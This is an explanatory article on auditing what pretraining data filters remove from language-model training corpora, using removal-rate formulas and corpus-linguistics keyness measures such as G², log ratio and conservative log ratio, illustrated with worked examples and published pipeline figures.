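# Auditing What Pretraining Data Interventions Remove with Corpus Linguistics Methods

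## Data interventions and the texts an audit compares

A large language model acquires most of its abilities during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words, mostly from the web. Developers discard much of the text they collect before pretraining begins. They drop spam, duplicates, pornography, pages in unwanted languages and text that a classifier scores as low quality, and sometimes text on subjects they would rather the model not learn. A *data intervention* is any step that removes, masks or down-weights text before a model trains on it.

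A developer who reports that a filter removed 1% of a corpus hasn't told readers which text it removed. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of authentic text (corpora), have long compared such collections to see how they differ. An auditor can do the same by comparing the words in the text a filter removed with the words in the text it kept. The arithmetic is simple, but the results are easy to misread when a filter removes little text, when people mix their units, or when several filters run in sequence.

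### From a web crawl to a training corpus

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) put its size at around 250 billion pages and 11 petabytes, with 3 to 5 billion new pages added each month. They describe the process of turning the crawl into a corpus as a series of functions, each applied to the output of the one before. A function scores each piece of text for usefulness, then uses a threshold or a probability to determine whether to keep it and, in some cases, how many times to include it.

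After extracting readable text from the web pages, developers commonly apply several further steps. Language identification uses a small classifier to estimate each document's language and drops documents that score too low for the language wanted. Heuristic rules discard documents by surface features such as length, share of symbols or internal repetition. Developers use blocklists to remove or flag texts that contain certain words, and they keep similar lists of web addresses. Classifiers learn a category, such as toxic or medical text, from labelled examples and identify the documents that belong to it. A quality score, produced by a rule or classifier, estimates how desirable a document is as training text. Deduplication removes exact or near copies. Token masking hides chosen words or word pieces from the model, or from the training objective, while keeping the rest of the document.

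Filters also differ in whether their designers specify what to remove or what to keep, a distinction drawn in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023). A filter that specifies what to keep can remove text that no one chose to exclude. The quality classifier used in the paper, which gives higher scores to text that resembles a set of reference texts, gave low scores to biomedical papers, code and academic writing.

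In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI reports starting with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules and language identification cut these to 38.7 billion, and deduplication cut them to 9.7 billion. The developers then sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality score and sampled from them, repeating some and leaving out others. The web portion of the final training mix held 3.15 billion documents, so sampling left out at least two thirds of the documents that had passed every filter. An audit should therefore cover down-weighting, even though it isn't usually called filtering.

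### Words, tokens and relative frequency

In corpus linguistics, a type is a distinct word form and a token is one occurrence of it, so *the dog saw the cat* contains five tokens and four types. Sharoff (2020), in *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora*, counted 8.7 billion word tokens in OpenWebText, a public replica of the corpus used to train the early language model GPT-2. These tokens belonged to about 31 million types, only 2.4 million of which occurred ten times or more. Machine-learning papers use "token" for the units a model reads, which are often fragments of words. The calculations below work with either kind of token, provided the auditor uses the same kind throughout.

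Even a plain ranking of words by frequency shows some of what a corpus contains. In Sharoff's list for OpenWebText, *stdclass*, an identifier from computer code, ranks about 2,180th, close to *prepared* and *wonderful*. Comparing two corpora, however, requires *relative frequency*, which is a word's occurrences divided by the total number of tokens in the corpus, usually expressed per million tokens.

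Raw word counts can mislead when an audit compares the data before and after an intervention. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour, used a blocklist that flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. The researchers replaced the flagged documents with documents drawn at random from the rest. If that 9.30% is also the share of tokens, refilling alone gives a word that appears in none of the flagged documents about 10% more occurrences. On average, refilling does not change the relative frequencies of words in the retained text.

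### Three sets and a two-by-two table

For any single step, the *input set* is the text that enters, the *removed set* is the text the step discards, and the *retained set* is the text it keeps. Every token in the input set ends up in exactly one of the other two, so a developer who has counted any two of the sets can calculate the third.

Kilgarriff (2001), in *Comparing Corpora*, uses a two-by-two table to compare one word across two corpora. The table counts the occurrences of that word and of all other words in each corpus. In an audit, the two corpora are the removed and retained sets. For example, a filter might receive a billion tokens and remove 1% of them, including a tenth of one word's 100,000 occurrences.

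| | Removed set | Retained set | Input set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| All other words | 9,990,000 | 989,910,000 | 999,900,000 |
| All tokens | 10,000,000 | 990,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The word's relative frequency is 1,000 per million in the removed set, 90.9 per million in the retained set and 100 per million in the input set. It is therefore 11 times as frequent in the removed set as in the retained set, but someone comparing the corpus before and after filtering would see only a drop from 100 to 90.9, a ratio of 0.91.

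### What removal rates imply for frequencies

Both ratios follow from two removal rates. Let *D* be the share of all tokens that the step removes, and let *d* be the share of one word's occurrences that it removes. The input set contains *N* tokens, of which *F* are occurrences of that word.

The removed set then has *DN* tokens, of which *dF* are the word, so the word's relative frequency there is *dF*/(*DN*). In the retained set it is (1 − *d*)*F* / ((1 − *D*)*N*). Dividing the first by the second cancels *F* and *N*:

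removed ÷ retained = [*d*/(1 − *d*)] / [*D*/(1 − *D*)]

The word's relative frequency in the input set is *F*/*N*. Dividing the retained frequency by that gives:

retained ÷ input = (1 − *d*) / (1 − *D*)

With *D* = 1% and *d* = 10%, the first formula gives (0.1/0.9) / (0.01/0.99) = 11 and the second gives 0.90/0.99 = 0.91, as in the table. Neither ratio depends on how common the word is. The first divides the odds that the filter removes an occurrence of this word, *d*/(1 − *d*), by the odds that it removes a token in general, *D*/(1 − *D*).

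The two measures behave very differently as the filter gets heavier:

| Share of the word removed (*d*) | Removed ÷ retained, *D* = 1% | Retained ÷ input, *D* = 1% | Removed ÷ retained, *D* = 50% | Retained ÷ input, *D* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.98 |
| 10% | 11 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 99 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 891 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.20 |

When a filter removes only 1% of the text, retained ÷ input is little more than the share of a word's occurrences that survive, so it changes little unless the filter removes a large part of them. For a word removed at ten times the general rate, the ratio falls by 9%, which is hard to notice in a list of thousands of words.

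Sampling makes the difference between the input and retained sets even harder to detect. In a million words from each, an auditor should expect about 100 and 91 occurrences of the example word, respectively. Even under the most favorable assumptions, such counts vary by about 10 from sample to sample, so the gap could easily be chance. A million words from the removed set would contain about 1,000 occurrences, far too many to attribute to chance. A developer with complete counts of the input and retained sets can still recover *d* by subtraction, but outsiders who have only samples usually cannot. If no one has kept the removed set, they have nothing better to compare.

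The identities hold for any class of tokens, including all the text in a subject area. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight model trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, gives token totals before and after each filtering stage for four kinds of web text. Rule-based filtering removed 63.0% of all tokens but only 15.4% of those in science and engineering pages. By the second identity, the share of science and engineering text should grow by a factor of 0.846/0.370, or about 2.3, and it did rise from 7.6% to 17.3%. This effect is easy to see in a before-and-after comparison because the filter removed so much text. The filter still removed about 0.6 trillion tokens of science and engineering text, so a rise in relative frequency is not evidence that a subject escaped filtering. The difference between subjects was partly deliberate, since Reflection wrote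 separate rules for each.

### Documents, sentences and tokens

The removal rate depends on the unit used to state it. Suppose a corpus consists of 1,000-word pages, and one page in a hundred contains a blocked word once, in a 20-word sentence. A filter that deletes whole documents removes 1% of the tokens, one that deletes sentences removes 0.02%, and one that deletes only the word removes 0.001%. All three remove every occurrence of the blocked word, but they also remove 999, 19 and 0 other words per affected page, respectively.

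Real documents vary in length, so the share of documents a filter removes can differ from the share of tokens it removes. In the web corpus C4, Longpre and colleagues found that documents their classifier rated highly toxic were 2.5 times as long as the average. A filter that removed 2% of documents, all of them that long, would remove 5% of the tokens. Document counts also understate removal when an intervention cuts passages from within documents. The last stage of deduplication in *Olmo 3* cut repeated passages and kept the rest of each document, which removed 14% of the bytes of text but reduced the number of documents only from 9.8 to 9.7 billion.

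Pipelines often mix units. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes one that removes noisy lines with one model and scores whole documents with another. *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to keep medical knowledge out of a model, uses a comparison filter that scores documents and removes the highest-scoring ones until they account for 20% of the corpus's tokens. *D* is therefore 20% for that filter, but the share of documents removed could be higher or lower. The formulas above give a meaningless number if *D* is a document rate and *d* is an occurrence rate.

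The unit of filtering also affects how much a filter damages knowledge it was meant to spare. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, likewise tried to remove medical knowledge while sparing neighbouring fields such as biology. They filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens, either by deleting whole documents or by picking out individual tokens, and trained models of 521 million parameters on the filtered data. When the two methods did equal damage to a model's predictions on medical text, token filtering did less damage to its predictions on biology. Medical documents contain a good deal of non-medical text, which a document filter also removes.

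Token masking complicates an audit because the masked text may still be in the training files. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. In the first, the model reads the masked words as context but receives no training signal for predicting them. In the second, a placeholder also replaces each masked word. A word count of the first version's files would show nothing missing, so an audit of that version needs to count only the words the model is trained to predict and treat the masked words as the removed set. The model can still learn something from the masked words as context.

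### Auditing a chain stage by stage

An intervention usually consists of several filters. The table below follows the web documents in *Olmo 3* through each stage. The last column shows what share of the documents reaching each stage were removed there, calculated backwards from the 38.7 billion that survived the rules. The published counts add up to about 3 billion more than the published starting total, so the shares for the first seven stages are approximate.

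| Stage | Documents removed (billions) | Share of documents reaching the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of web addresses | 2.3 | 1% |
| Length rules | 103.4 | 41% |
| Symbol rules | 56.5 | 38% |
| Internal repetition | 32.1 | 34% |
| Line-level edits | 7.1 | 12% |
| English identification | 6.2 | 11% |
| Sentence-level rules | 9.3 | 19% |
| Exact deduplication | 25.9 | 67% |
| Near-duplicate removal | 3.0 | 23% |
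| Repeated passages | 0.1 | 1% |

The address blocklist, aimed at spam and adult content, accounts for about 1% of everything the chain removed. If an auditor pooled all the removed documents and listed their most characteristic words, the list would reflect very short pages and duplicates and hide the blocklist's effect. To find out what the blocklist did, the auditor needs to compare the documents it removed with those it kept.

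Stages can also cancel each other out. Suppose one filter removes half of all tokens and 80% of one word's occurrences, and a second then removes 60% of the remaining tokens and none of the word. A fifth of the tokens and a fifth of the word's occurrences remain, so comparing the raw crawl with the final corpus would show no change in the word's relative frequency. The retained ÷ input ratio is 0.4 for the first stage and 2.5 for the second. These ratios multiply along a chain, here to 1. The removed ÷ retained ratios do not multiply, so an auditor has to calculate each from its own removed and retained sets.

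The Olmo team describe their filtering rules as commutative, meaning that the same documents survive whichever rule runs first, and they put the slow language classifier late to save computing time. But the order does determine which stage removes a given document. The length rules remove a very short French page if they run first, and the language classifier removes it if that runs first. In the order the team chose, English identification removed 2.4% of the original pool but 11% of the documents that reached it, and neither figure gives the share of non-English pages in the crawl. To find out what a filter would remove by itself, an auditor has to run it on the original input.

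The amount lost in such interactions varies. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) tested whether to run a quality classifier first on a corpus of European Portuguese and exempt high-scoring documents from the rules. This kept only 0.4% more documents than the rules alone, and the developers dropped the idea. Reflection made the opposite decision for technical text. Its developers applied a widely used set of rules to technical web pages they had already chosen for training, and found that the rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens, some 1.8 trillion in all. These results do not contradict each other, because the tests used different corpora and different units. A 0.4% gain across a whole corpus could still be a large share of one small field within it, which a corpus-wide total would not show.

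Good accounting at each stage can be simple. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) gives an input, an output, a filter rule and a retention rate for each of its six phases. Its exact deduplication kept 1,182,360 of 1,372,052 documents (86.17%), and the paper reports the loss by source, which was 17.27% for one web collection, 5.49% for another and 0.16% for Somali Wikipedia. This breakdown shows that deduplication raised Wikipedia's share of the documents, though no one had decided to favour it.

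### Random removal as a baseline

Removing a large part of a corpus changes it, even if the documents are chosen at random. Longpre and colleagues faced this problem when they trained models on C4 filtered for toxicity. The strictest threshold left 61% of the data, and average performance on question answering fell by 2.7% relative to a model trained on all of it. They note that the fall may come from having less training data overall. A quality filter that left 73% of the data improved performance by 1.2%, so the amount of data is not the only factor, but a model trained on a random 61% would have tested its effect directly.

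Random removal also provides a baseline for word frequencies. If removal is random, every word's expected removal rate equals the overall rate, *d* = *D*, and both frequency ratios should be close to 1. Reflection uses the same reasoning to evaluate filters by text quality. It defines a filter's efficiency as the increase in the text's average quality score divided by the share of tokens removed, so random removal has an expected efficiency of zero.

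The range that counts as "close to 1" has to be measured, because random variation differs from word to word. Kilgarriff randomly divided 820 long texts from the written part of the British National Corpus into two halves and calculated how far each word's counts departed from an even split. If he had shuffled individual words instead, his measure would have averaged 0.5. It averaged 18.76 for the ten most common words and exceeded 0.5 in every frequency band. Words cluster in documents, so two random sets of documents differ far more than two random sets of words. The baseline for a filter that removes documents must therefore also remove whole documents at random.

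An audit should compare a filter with many random removals of the same size. In *Corpus similarity and homogeneity via word frequency* (1996), Kilgarriff and Raphael Salkie proposed a similar procedure, in which a corpus is split into random halves by text, the word lists are compared, and the process is repeated with new halves. For a filter, the auditor draws documents at random from the input set until they contain as many tokens as the removed set, computes the ratios for every word, and repeats the draw. If a word's ratio under the real filter lies well outside the range of the random draws, the word has lost more, or less, than the volume of removal explains.

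The random baseline matters most for claims that a filter has eliminated words from a corpus. If half the documents are removed at random, a word that appeared in three documents has about a one in eight chance of disappearing. Most of the 31 million types that Sharoff counted in OpenWebText occur fewer than ten times, so even random removal would eliminate many of them. If a filter selects largely by document length, a simple random sample is too weak a baseline. Comparing the removed documents with random documents of the same lengths shows whether the filter removed particular words for reasons other than length.

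## Keyness and the words a filter removes most

An auditor who calculates a frequency ratio for every word in the removed set gets a list of perhaps millions of entries, and has to sort it so that the words worth reading come first. Linguists sort such lists by *keyness*, a measure of how much more frequent a word is in one corpus than in another. They call the corpus under study the target, the corpus they compare it with the reference, and the words at the top of the list keywords. In an audit, the removed set is the target and the retained set is the reference. Different measures of keyness put very different words at the top, so an auditor needs to know how each one ranks words.

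### Dunning's test and the problem of rare words

Early comparisons used Pearson's chi-squared test, a standard check on whether a gap between counts is larger than chance would produce. Hofland and Johansson used it in 1982 to compare a million words of American English with a million words of British English (Rayson and Potts, 2020, *Analysing keyword lists*).

The chi-squared test approximates counts with a normal distribution, which works only if the expected counts are reasonably large. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, showed that this approximation can fail badly for rare words. If a word is expected 0.1 times in a 100-word sample, the probability of seeing it at least once is 0.095, but the normal approximation gives 0.0022, which makes the event look about 40 times less likely than it is. Rare words are too important to ignore,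 because in typical newswire text, words with a frequency below one in 50,000 make up 20–30% of the total and include nearly all the technical jargon.

Dunning proposed a likelihood ratio instead. It compares two explanations of a word's counts, that the word has the same rate in both corpora or that it has a separate rate in each. For each explanation, the analyst finds the rates that make the observed counts most probable. The statistic is minus twice the logarithm of the ratio of the shared-rate probability to the separate-rate probability. It is zero when the word's rate is the same in both corpora, and it grows as a shared rate becomes less plausible. When Dunning simulated a comparison of 100 words with 10,000, the statistic stayed close to its theoretical distribution, while Pearson's deviated far from it. A filter that removes 1% of a corpus produces almost the same size imbalance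 between the removed and kept text.

Dunning used the log-likelihood test, or G², to find pairs of words that tend to occur together. Rayson and Garside (2000), in *Comparing Corpora using Frequency Profiling*, applied it to keywords, and it became the default. Sönning (2023), in *Evaluation of keyness metrics*, surveyed 47 keyness studies and found that about 80% ranked words by G².

### Calculating G²

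Rayson and Potts give the formula in a form that needs only the counts of one word and the sizes of the two corpora:

G² = 2 × [*a* ln(*a*/*E*₁) + *b* ln(*b*/*E*₂)]

In an audit, the word occurs *a* times in the removed set and *b* times in the retained set. *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the expected counts if the word's occurrences were divided between the sets in proportion to their sizes. If the removed set has *n*₁ tokens and the retained set has *n*₂, then *E*₁ = *n*₁(*a* + *b*)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂) and *E*₂ = *n*₂(*a* + *b*)/(*n*₁ + *n*₂). The logarithms are natural, and a count of zero adds nothing to the sum.

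Suppose a filter removes 10 million tokens and retains 990 million. Word A occurs 1,000 times in the removed set and 9,000 times in the retained set. The removed set has 1% of all tokens, so the expected counts are 100 and 9,900:

G² = 2 × [1,000 ln(1,000/100) + 9,000 ln(9,000/9,900)] = 2 × [2,302.6 − 857.8] ≈ 2,890

Word B is much more common, with 105,000 occurrences in the removed set and 9,895,000 in the retained set, against expected counts of 100,000 and 9,900,000:

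G² = 2 × [105,000 ln(1.05) + 9,895,000 ln(0.99949)] = 2 × [5,122.97 − 4,998.74] ≈ 248

Dunning's full statistic also includes the counts of all other words. Rayson and Potts leave these out because they contribute a nearly constant amount and do not affect the ranking. Including them would raise word B's score from 248 to 251.

If the filter removed occurrences independently and without regard to the word, G² would exceed 10.83 about once in a thousand times. Analysts often use that value as a threshold. Both words exceed it easily, but only word A's loss is large enough to matter. The filter removed 10% of word A's occurrences and 1.05% of word B's, compared with 1% of all tokens. If it had removed word B at the general rate, the retained set would have 5,000 more occurrences of the word than its current 9,895,000, a difference of 0.05%.

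G² also has no sign. A word the filter removed unusually rarely can score as high as one it removed unusually often, so the auditor has to check whether *a* is above or below *E*₁.

### Significance at web scale

The removal rates *d* (for one word) and *D* (for all tokens) show why word B scores so high. Since *a*/*E*₁ equals *d*/*D* and *b*/*E*₂ equals (1 − *d*)/(1 − *D*), a word with *F* occurrences in the input set has

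G² = 2*F* × [*d* ln(*d*/*D*) + (1 − *d*) ln((1 − *d*)/(1 − *D*))]

The part in brackets depends only on the removal rates, so if the corpus doubles in size and the rates stay the same, *F* doubles and so does G². In an example with invented words from Rayson and Potts, a word that occurs 100 times in one 10,000-word corpus and 50 times in another has a G² of 16.99. With ten times as much text and the same proportions, G² is 169.90. In the larger corpora, counts of 1,000 and 824 give a G² of 17.01, although the difference in relative frequency is far smaller.

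Word B would score 9.9 in a corpus of 40 million tokens, missing the threshold, and about 248,000 in a corpus of a trillion tokens. At that size, a word as common as word A (10 per million) passes the threshold if the filter removes 1.011% of its occurrences instead of 1%. Developers now train on tens of trillions of tokens, and no real filter treats words that evenly, so nearly every word of ordinary frequency will be "significant" whatever the filter does.

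The manual for WordSmith Tools, the program that made keyword lists popular, shows how different the method's original setting was. *How Key Words are calculated* gives an example in which *the* makes up 5% of a text and 6% of the reference corpus, and states that *the* will not turn out to be key. This is true of a short text, since G² would be below 2 for 1,000 words. With the same percentages, G² would be about 17,500 for sets as large as the removed and retained sets in the worked example.

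A stricter threshold would exclude word B, but it would also exclude words that matter more. Word C occurs only 20 times in the input set, and the filter removes half of those occurrences. Its G² is 65, so it ranks below word B.

### Log ratio and its opposite fault

In *Log Ratio* (2014), a post for the corpus research centre CASS at Lancaster University, Andrew Hardie proposed a measure of how large a frequency difference is. Hardie argued that log-likelihood measures how much evidence there is for a difference, whereas people reading a keyword list usually want to know its size. The log ratio is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between a word's relative frequency in the target and its relative frequency in the reference. Zero means the frequencies are equal, and each additional point means the ratio doubles.

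Word A has a relative frequency of 100 per million in the removed set and 9.09 per million in the retained set, a ratio of 11 and a log ratio of 3.46. Word B has frequencies of 10,500 and 9,995 per million and a log ratio of 0.07. The log ratio depends only on *d* and *D*, so it does not grow with the size of the corpus. Word C, which had a very low G², has a log ratio of 6.63.

Ratios are unstable when counts are small. If a word occurs once in the removed set, a second occurrence would add a whole point to its log ratio. If it never occurs in the retained set, the ratio requires division by zero. Hardie avoids this by replacing the zero with 0.5, but without a mathematical justification, as Evert notes in *Measuring Keyness* (2022). Word D occurs once in the entire input set, and the filter happened to remove it. With Hardie's substitute, its log ratio is 7.63, the highest of the four words.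 A filter that removed 1% of tokens at random would remove about 10,000 of every million words that occur only once, and all 10,000 would rank above word A.

Gries (2025), in *Not just frequency*, found both faults when comparing the academic texts in the Brown corpus of American English with the rest of that corpus. The top 50 words by G² included *of*, *is*, *the*, *by* and *in*. On a measure of association that ignores word frequency, thousands of words tied for first place because they occurred only in the academic texts. A random sample of them included *brucellosis*, *cardiomegaly* and *height-to-diameter*.

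*Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) recommends a common compromise, which is to use significance to decide which words stay on the list and effect size to order them. This would drop word D, whose G² is 9.2, and rank the others C, A, B. It is an improvement, but Evert found that a significance filter hardly reduces the log ratio's preference for rare words. A word whose only two occurrences were removed has a G² of 18.4, which passes the usual threshold, and a log ratio of 8.63. If both occurrences were on the same page, removing that page would put the word near the top of the list.

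### Smoothing, priors and conservative estimates

The simplest remedy is to add a constant to both frequencies before dividing, a form of smoothing. Kilgarriff (2009), in *Simple maths for keywords*, made the constant a setting that users can change, and showed its effect with three invented words:

| Word | Target (per million) | Reference (per million) | Ratio after adding 1 | Ratio after adding 100 | Ratio after adding 1,000 |
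|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *obscurish* | 10 | 0 | 11.0 | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| *middling* | 200 | 100 | 1.99 | 1.50 | 1.09 |
| *common* | 12,000 | 10,000 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

Each constant puts a different word first. Kilgarriff regarded this as an advantage because some researchers want to study rare words and others common ones. He set the default to 100 in the corpus tool Sketch Engine, which would be too high for many audits. An auditor may be looking for a technical term with a frequency of one per million, and adding 100 to both frequencies would hide almost any change in it. Because the constant is in units per million, adding it also has a different effect from adding one to the raw counts.

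Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, developed a statistical form of smoothing to find the words that distinguish Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches. Their method begins with a prior, an assumption about each word's frequency before looking at either corpus. It works as if the analyst had added the same extra text to both corpora. If this text has α₀ tokens and the word accounts for α of them, the difference in log-odds is

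δ = ln[(*a* + α)/(*n*₁ + α₀ − *a* − α)] − ln[(*b* + α)/(*n*₂ + α₀ − *b* − α)]

The prior is *informative* when α reflects how common each word is in some background text, such as the input set, rather than being the same for every word. Dividing δ by its approximate standard error, √[1/(*a* + α) + 1/(*b* + α)], gives a z-score. A rare word has a large standard error, so its z-score is low even if its ratio is extreme.

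Evert recommends a conservative log ratio, LRC. The analyst calculates a confidence interval for the log ratio (a range of values compatible with the counts) and widens it to allow for the number of words on the list. The score is the end of the interval nearest to zero, or zero if the interval includes zero. Without the widening, a list of 500,000 words tested at a threshold of one in a thousand would produce about 500 false positives, even if the filter were random and the test's assumptions held.

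The table compares these measures on the four example words. The z-scores use a prior of one million tokens with the word frequencies of the input set, and the LRC values are calculated for an assumed list of one million words.

| | Word A | Word B | Word C | Word D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrences removed | 1,000 | 105,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Occurrences retained | 9,000 | 9,895,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Share removed | 10% | 1.05% | 50% | 100% |
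| G² | 2,890 | 248 | 65 | 9.2 |
| Log ratio | 3.46 | 0.07 | 6.63 | 7.63 |
| Ratio after adding 1 per million | 10.0 | 1.05 | 1.98 | 1.10 |
| Ratio after adding 100 per million | 1.83 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| z-score with informative prior | 70 | 15 | 10 | 0.4 |
| LRC | 3.2 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0 |

The z-score fixes the problem with word D but still ranks word B above word C. Like G², it measures evidence, and it grows with the square root of the corpus size. *Distinguishing words*, a guide for the Python package topica, treats z-scores beyond 1.96 as roughly significant at the 95% level. Nearly every common word in a web corpus would pass that cut-off. An auditor who uses this method should therefore report δ as well as z.

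LRC gives the most useful order here, with A and C well ahead of B and D. Its intervals still assume that occurrences are independent, which they are not. For example, all 10 lost occurrences of word C could come from a single page. Evert advises counting documents instead of tokens where possible.

### The reference set and the length of the list

The choice of reference corpus is open to debate in most keyword studies. Kilgarriff observes that keyword lists work best when the two corpora match in every respect except the one of interest, and that poor matching is often what confuses users most. If an auditor compared the removed set with a general corpus of books and newspapers, the list would fill with words typical of web pages, whether or not the filter had anything to do with them. The retained set from the same step is a closer match because it comes from the same crawl and has been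 through the same earlier filters. Linguists also compare one part of a collection with the rest. In a study described by Rayson and Potts, Jonathan Culpeper compared each main character's lines in *Romeo and Juliet* with those of all the other characters, so that features of the play as a whole would not appear as features of one character.

The input set is a poorer reference because it contains the removed set. The ratio of removed to input frequency is *d*/*D*, which cannot exceed 1/*D*. If a filter removes half of all tokens, no word can have a ratio above 2 or a log ratio above 1, even if the filter removes every occurrence of it.

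There is no agreed cutoff for a keyword list. Gabrielatos and Marchi (2012), in *Keyness*, found that the vast majority of studies examine only a subset of keywords, almost always the top N by whichever measure they used. Rayson and Potts discuss a study of cancer patients' interviews and forum posts that analysed the top 300 keywords for each of two groups. All the p-values were below 0.00000001, so they were no help in choosing a cutoff. An audit can use a cutoff that readers can interpret, such as including every word whose removal rate was at least twice the overall rate, with LRC or a similar interval to exclude chance results. Publishing the complete table of counts would let others apply a different cutoff.

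Rare words can also matter as a group even when none of them would make the list individually. Culpeper assigned words to semantic categories and calculated keyness for each category. Only 5 of the 77 items in Romeo's key categories were also keywords individually. An auditor could likewise add up the counts for all disease names, or all programming languages, before applying any of the formulas above.

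### Spellings and senses

Keyness depends on what the software counts as a word. Rayson and Potts give the example of *todo*, *to-do* and *to do*, which need consistent treatment in both corpora. Converting everything to lower case merges *Polish* with *polish*. Spelling variation can also change the results. In a study they cite of early modern English texts, standardising the spelling reordered the keywords, and the rank correlation between the old and new lists was as low as 0.6, where 1 would mean the same order. They expect similar effects in social media, email and text messages, which resemble much of what a web crawl collects. In languages with many inflected forms, such as Finnish, a word's occurrences are spread over so many forms that each may be too rare to stand out, so counting dictionary forms may work better.

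A filter may also define words differently from the auditor's software. If a blocklist matches character strings inside longer words, or phrases of two or three words, a list of single words won't show clearly what the blocklist matched. For phrases, the auditor can apply the same formulas to sequences of words.

Words with several senses are harder to deal with, because a heavy loss in one sense can look like a mild loss of the word. Suppose 5% of the occurrences of *cell* have the biological sense, and a filter that removes 1% of all tokens removes half of these occurrences and 1% of the rest. *Cell* then loses 3.45% of its occurrences and has a log ratio of 1.8, whereas the biological sense alone would have a log ratio of 6.6.

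Keywords can also be hard to interpret, as Wulff and Gries (2024) found in *CLLT 'versus' Corpora and IJCL* when they compared about ten years of articles from three linguistics journals. One keyword, *Walter*, came from the name of the publisher, Walter de Gruyter. To avoid reading thousands of examples, they trained a model of word similarity on the articles and looked up the 14 words most similar to each of the top 3,000 keywords. The same technique would help with web text, where a name in a page footer can appear on thousands of pages.

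### Setting aside a blocklist's own terms

When a blocklist deletes whole documents, all of its terms have a removal rate of 100%, so they will crowd the top of the keyword list under any measure that very common words don't dominate. An auditor who looked only at the top 300 keywords for a filter with 400 blocked terms might see little except the blocklist that produced the removed set, which the developer already had. Rayson and Potts describe a milder version of this problem in ordinary keyword studies, where the strongest keywords tend to reveal obvious patterns. These confirm that the technique is working but give the analyst more unsurprising words to get through.

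The blocked terms are still useful for checking the filter. If a blocked term occurs in the retained set, the filter may have missed a spelling or split words differently from the auditor's software. After this check, the auditor should report the list again without the blocked terms, their inflected forms and their spelling variants. The second list describes the rest of the text on the deleted pages, which is nearly everything the filter removed and which nobody specified for removal.

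For example, a blocklist of drug names might also remove pages about addiction treatment, pharmacy and court cases. The words *clinic*, *dosage* and *sentencing* would rank below several hundred drug names on a combined list but near the top of the second list. The auditor could then judge whether the developer meant to lose those pages.

Classifiers produce a less exact form of circularity. A classifier trained on examples of toxic text will tend to remove words typical of those examples, but it has no definite word list that an auditor could set aside. The auditor can at least set aside the words that define the target category in the classifier's instructions or labelling guide, and report them.

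### Words removed at the general rate

A keyword list shows differences between two corpora but not similarities. Hardie uses the term *lockwords* for words whose relative frequencies are nearly equal in the two corpora, and Hardie's log ratio can identify them because their scores are close to zero.

Lockwords can be among the most important results of an audit. If *diagnosis* has a log ratio near zero under a filter meant to remove medical text, the filter removed that word at about the same rate as text overall. Under Reflection's rule-based filtering, a lockword removed at exactly the overall rate would have lost 63% of its occurrences without appearing on any keyword list.

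Similar words can also fall on opposite sides of a cut-off. Rayson and Potts cite Paul Baker's comparison of two sets of stories, in which *large* was a keyword for one set, though related words such as *huge* may have been about equally common in both. A reader who saw only the keywords might have concluded that size in general was a distinctive theme. An auditor who finds one word from a subject on the list should look up its near-synonyms before drawing conclusions about that subject.

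A low G² does not establish that a word is a lockword, because there may only be too little data. If a word occurs 100 times and a filter that removes 1% of tokens removes one of those occurrences, the log ratio is exactly zero. But even if the occurrences were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the word's removal rate would run from about 0.03% to 5.4%, which corresponds to log ratios from −5.3 to 2.5. An auditor needs a narrow interval around zero to claim that a filter spared or missed a word.

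### How the measures perform in comparisons

Sönning tested how well 32 measures find the verbs typical of academic writing. The target was academic articles and the reference was fiction, both from the Corpus of Contemporary American English. Sönning divided the texts into 100 subsets, each with about 260 academic and 260 fiction texts, and used each measure to rank the same 700 verbs in every subset. The answer key was 223 verbs from an existing academic word list. A measure's coverage was the share of those verbs in its top 223, and its reliability was how consistent its rankings were across subsets.

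G², the most widely used measure, had a coverage of 0.48 and a reliability of 0.81. Ordering the verbs randomly would give a coverage of about 0.32, so G² did only moderately better than chance. The Wilcoxon rank sum test, which compares a word's frequency in individual texts instead of pooling the texts, scored 0.75 and 0.93. The difference between the two corpora in the share of texts containing the word scored similarly, at 0.75 and 0.92. Subtracting relative frequencies did almost as well and had better coverage than dividing them. Sönning had expected the ratio to do better, and suggests that subtraction benefits from favouring words that are common in the target.

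Other researchers have also found G² weak in comparisons, but they don't agree on a replacement. Wulff and Gries write that Paquot and Bestgen (2009) preferred a t-test on the frequencies in individual texts to both G² and the Wilcoxon test in *Distinctive words in academic writing*.

These results apply only partly to filter audits. The compilers of the academic word list selected verbs partly for being frequent and widespread, so, as Sönning acknowledges, the test may favour measures that rank such words highly. Those words are useful for language teaching, but an auditor may be looking for a narrow subject that a filter has almost eliminated. The texts in the test also averaged about 5,000 words, much longer than many web pages, and Sönning calls for tests on shorter ones. A test closer to an audit would remove known documents from a web corpus, such as all those on one subject, and check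 which measures rank that subject's vocabulary highest.

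## Dispersion and the sources of a loss

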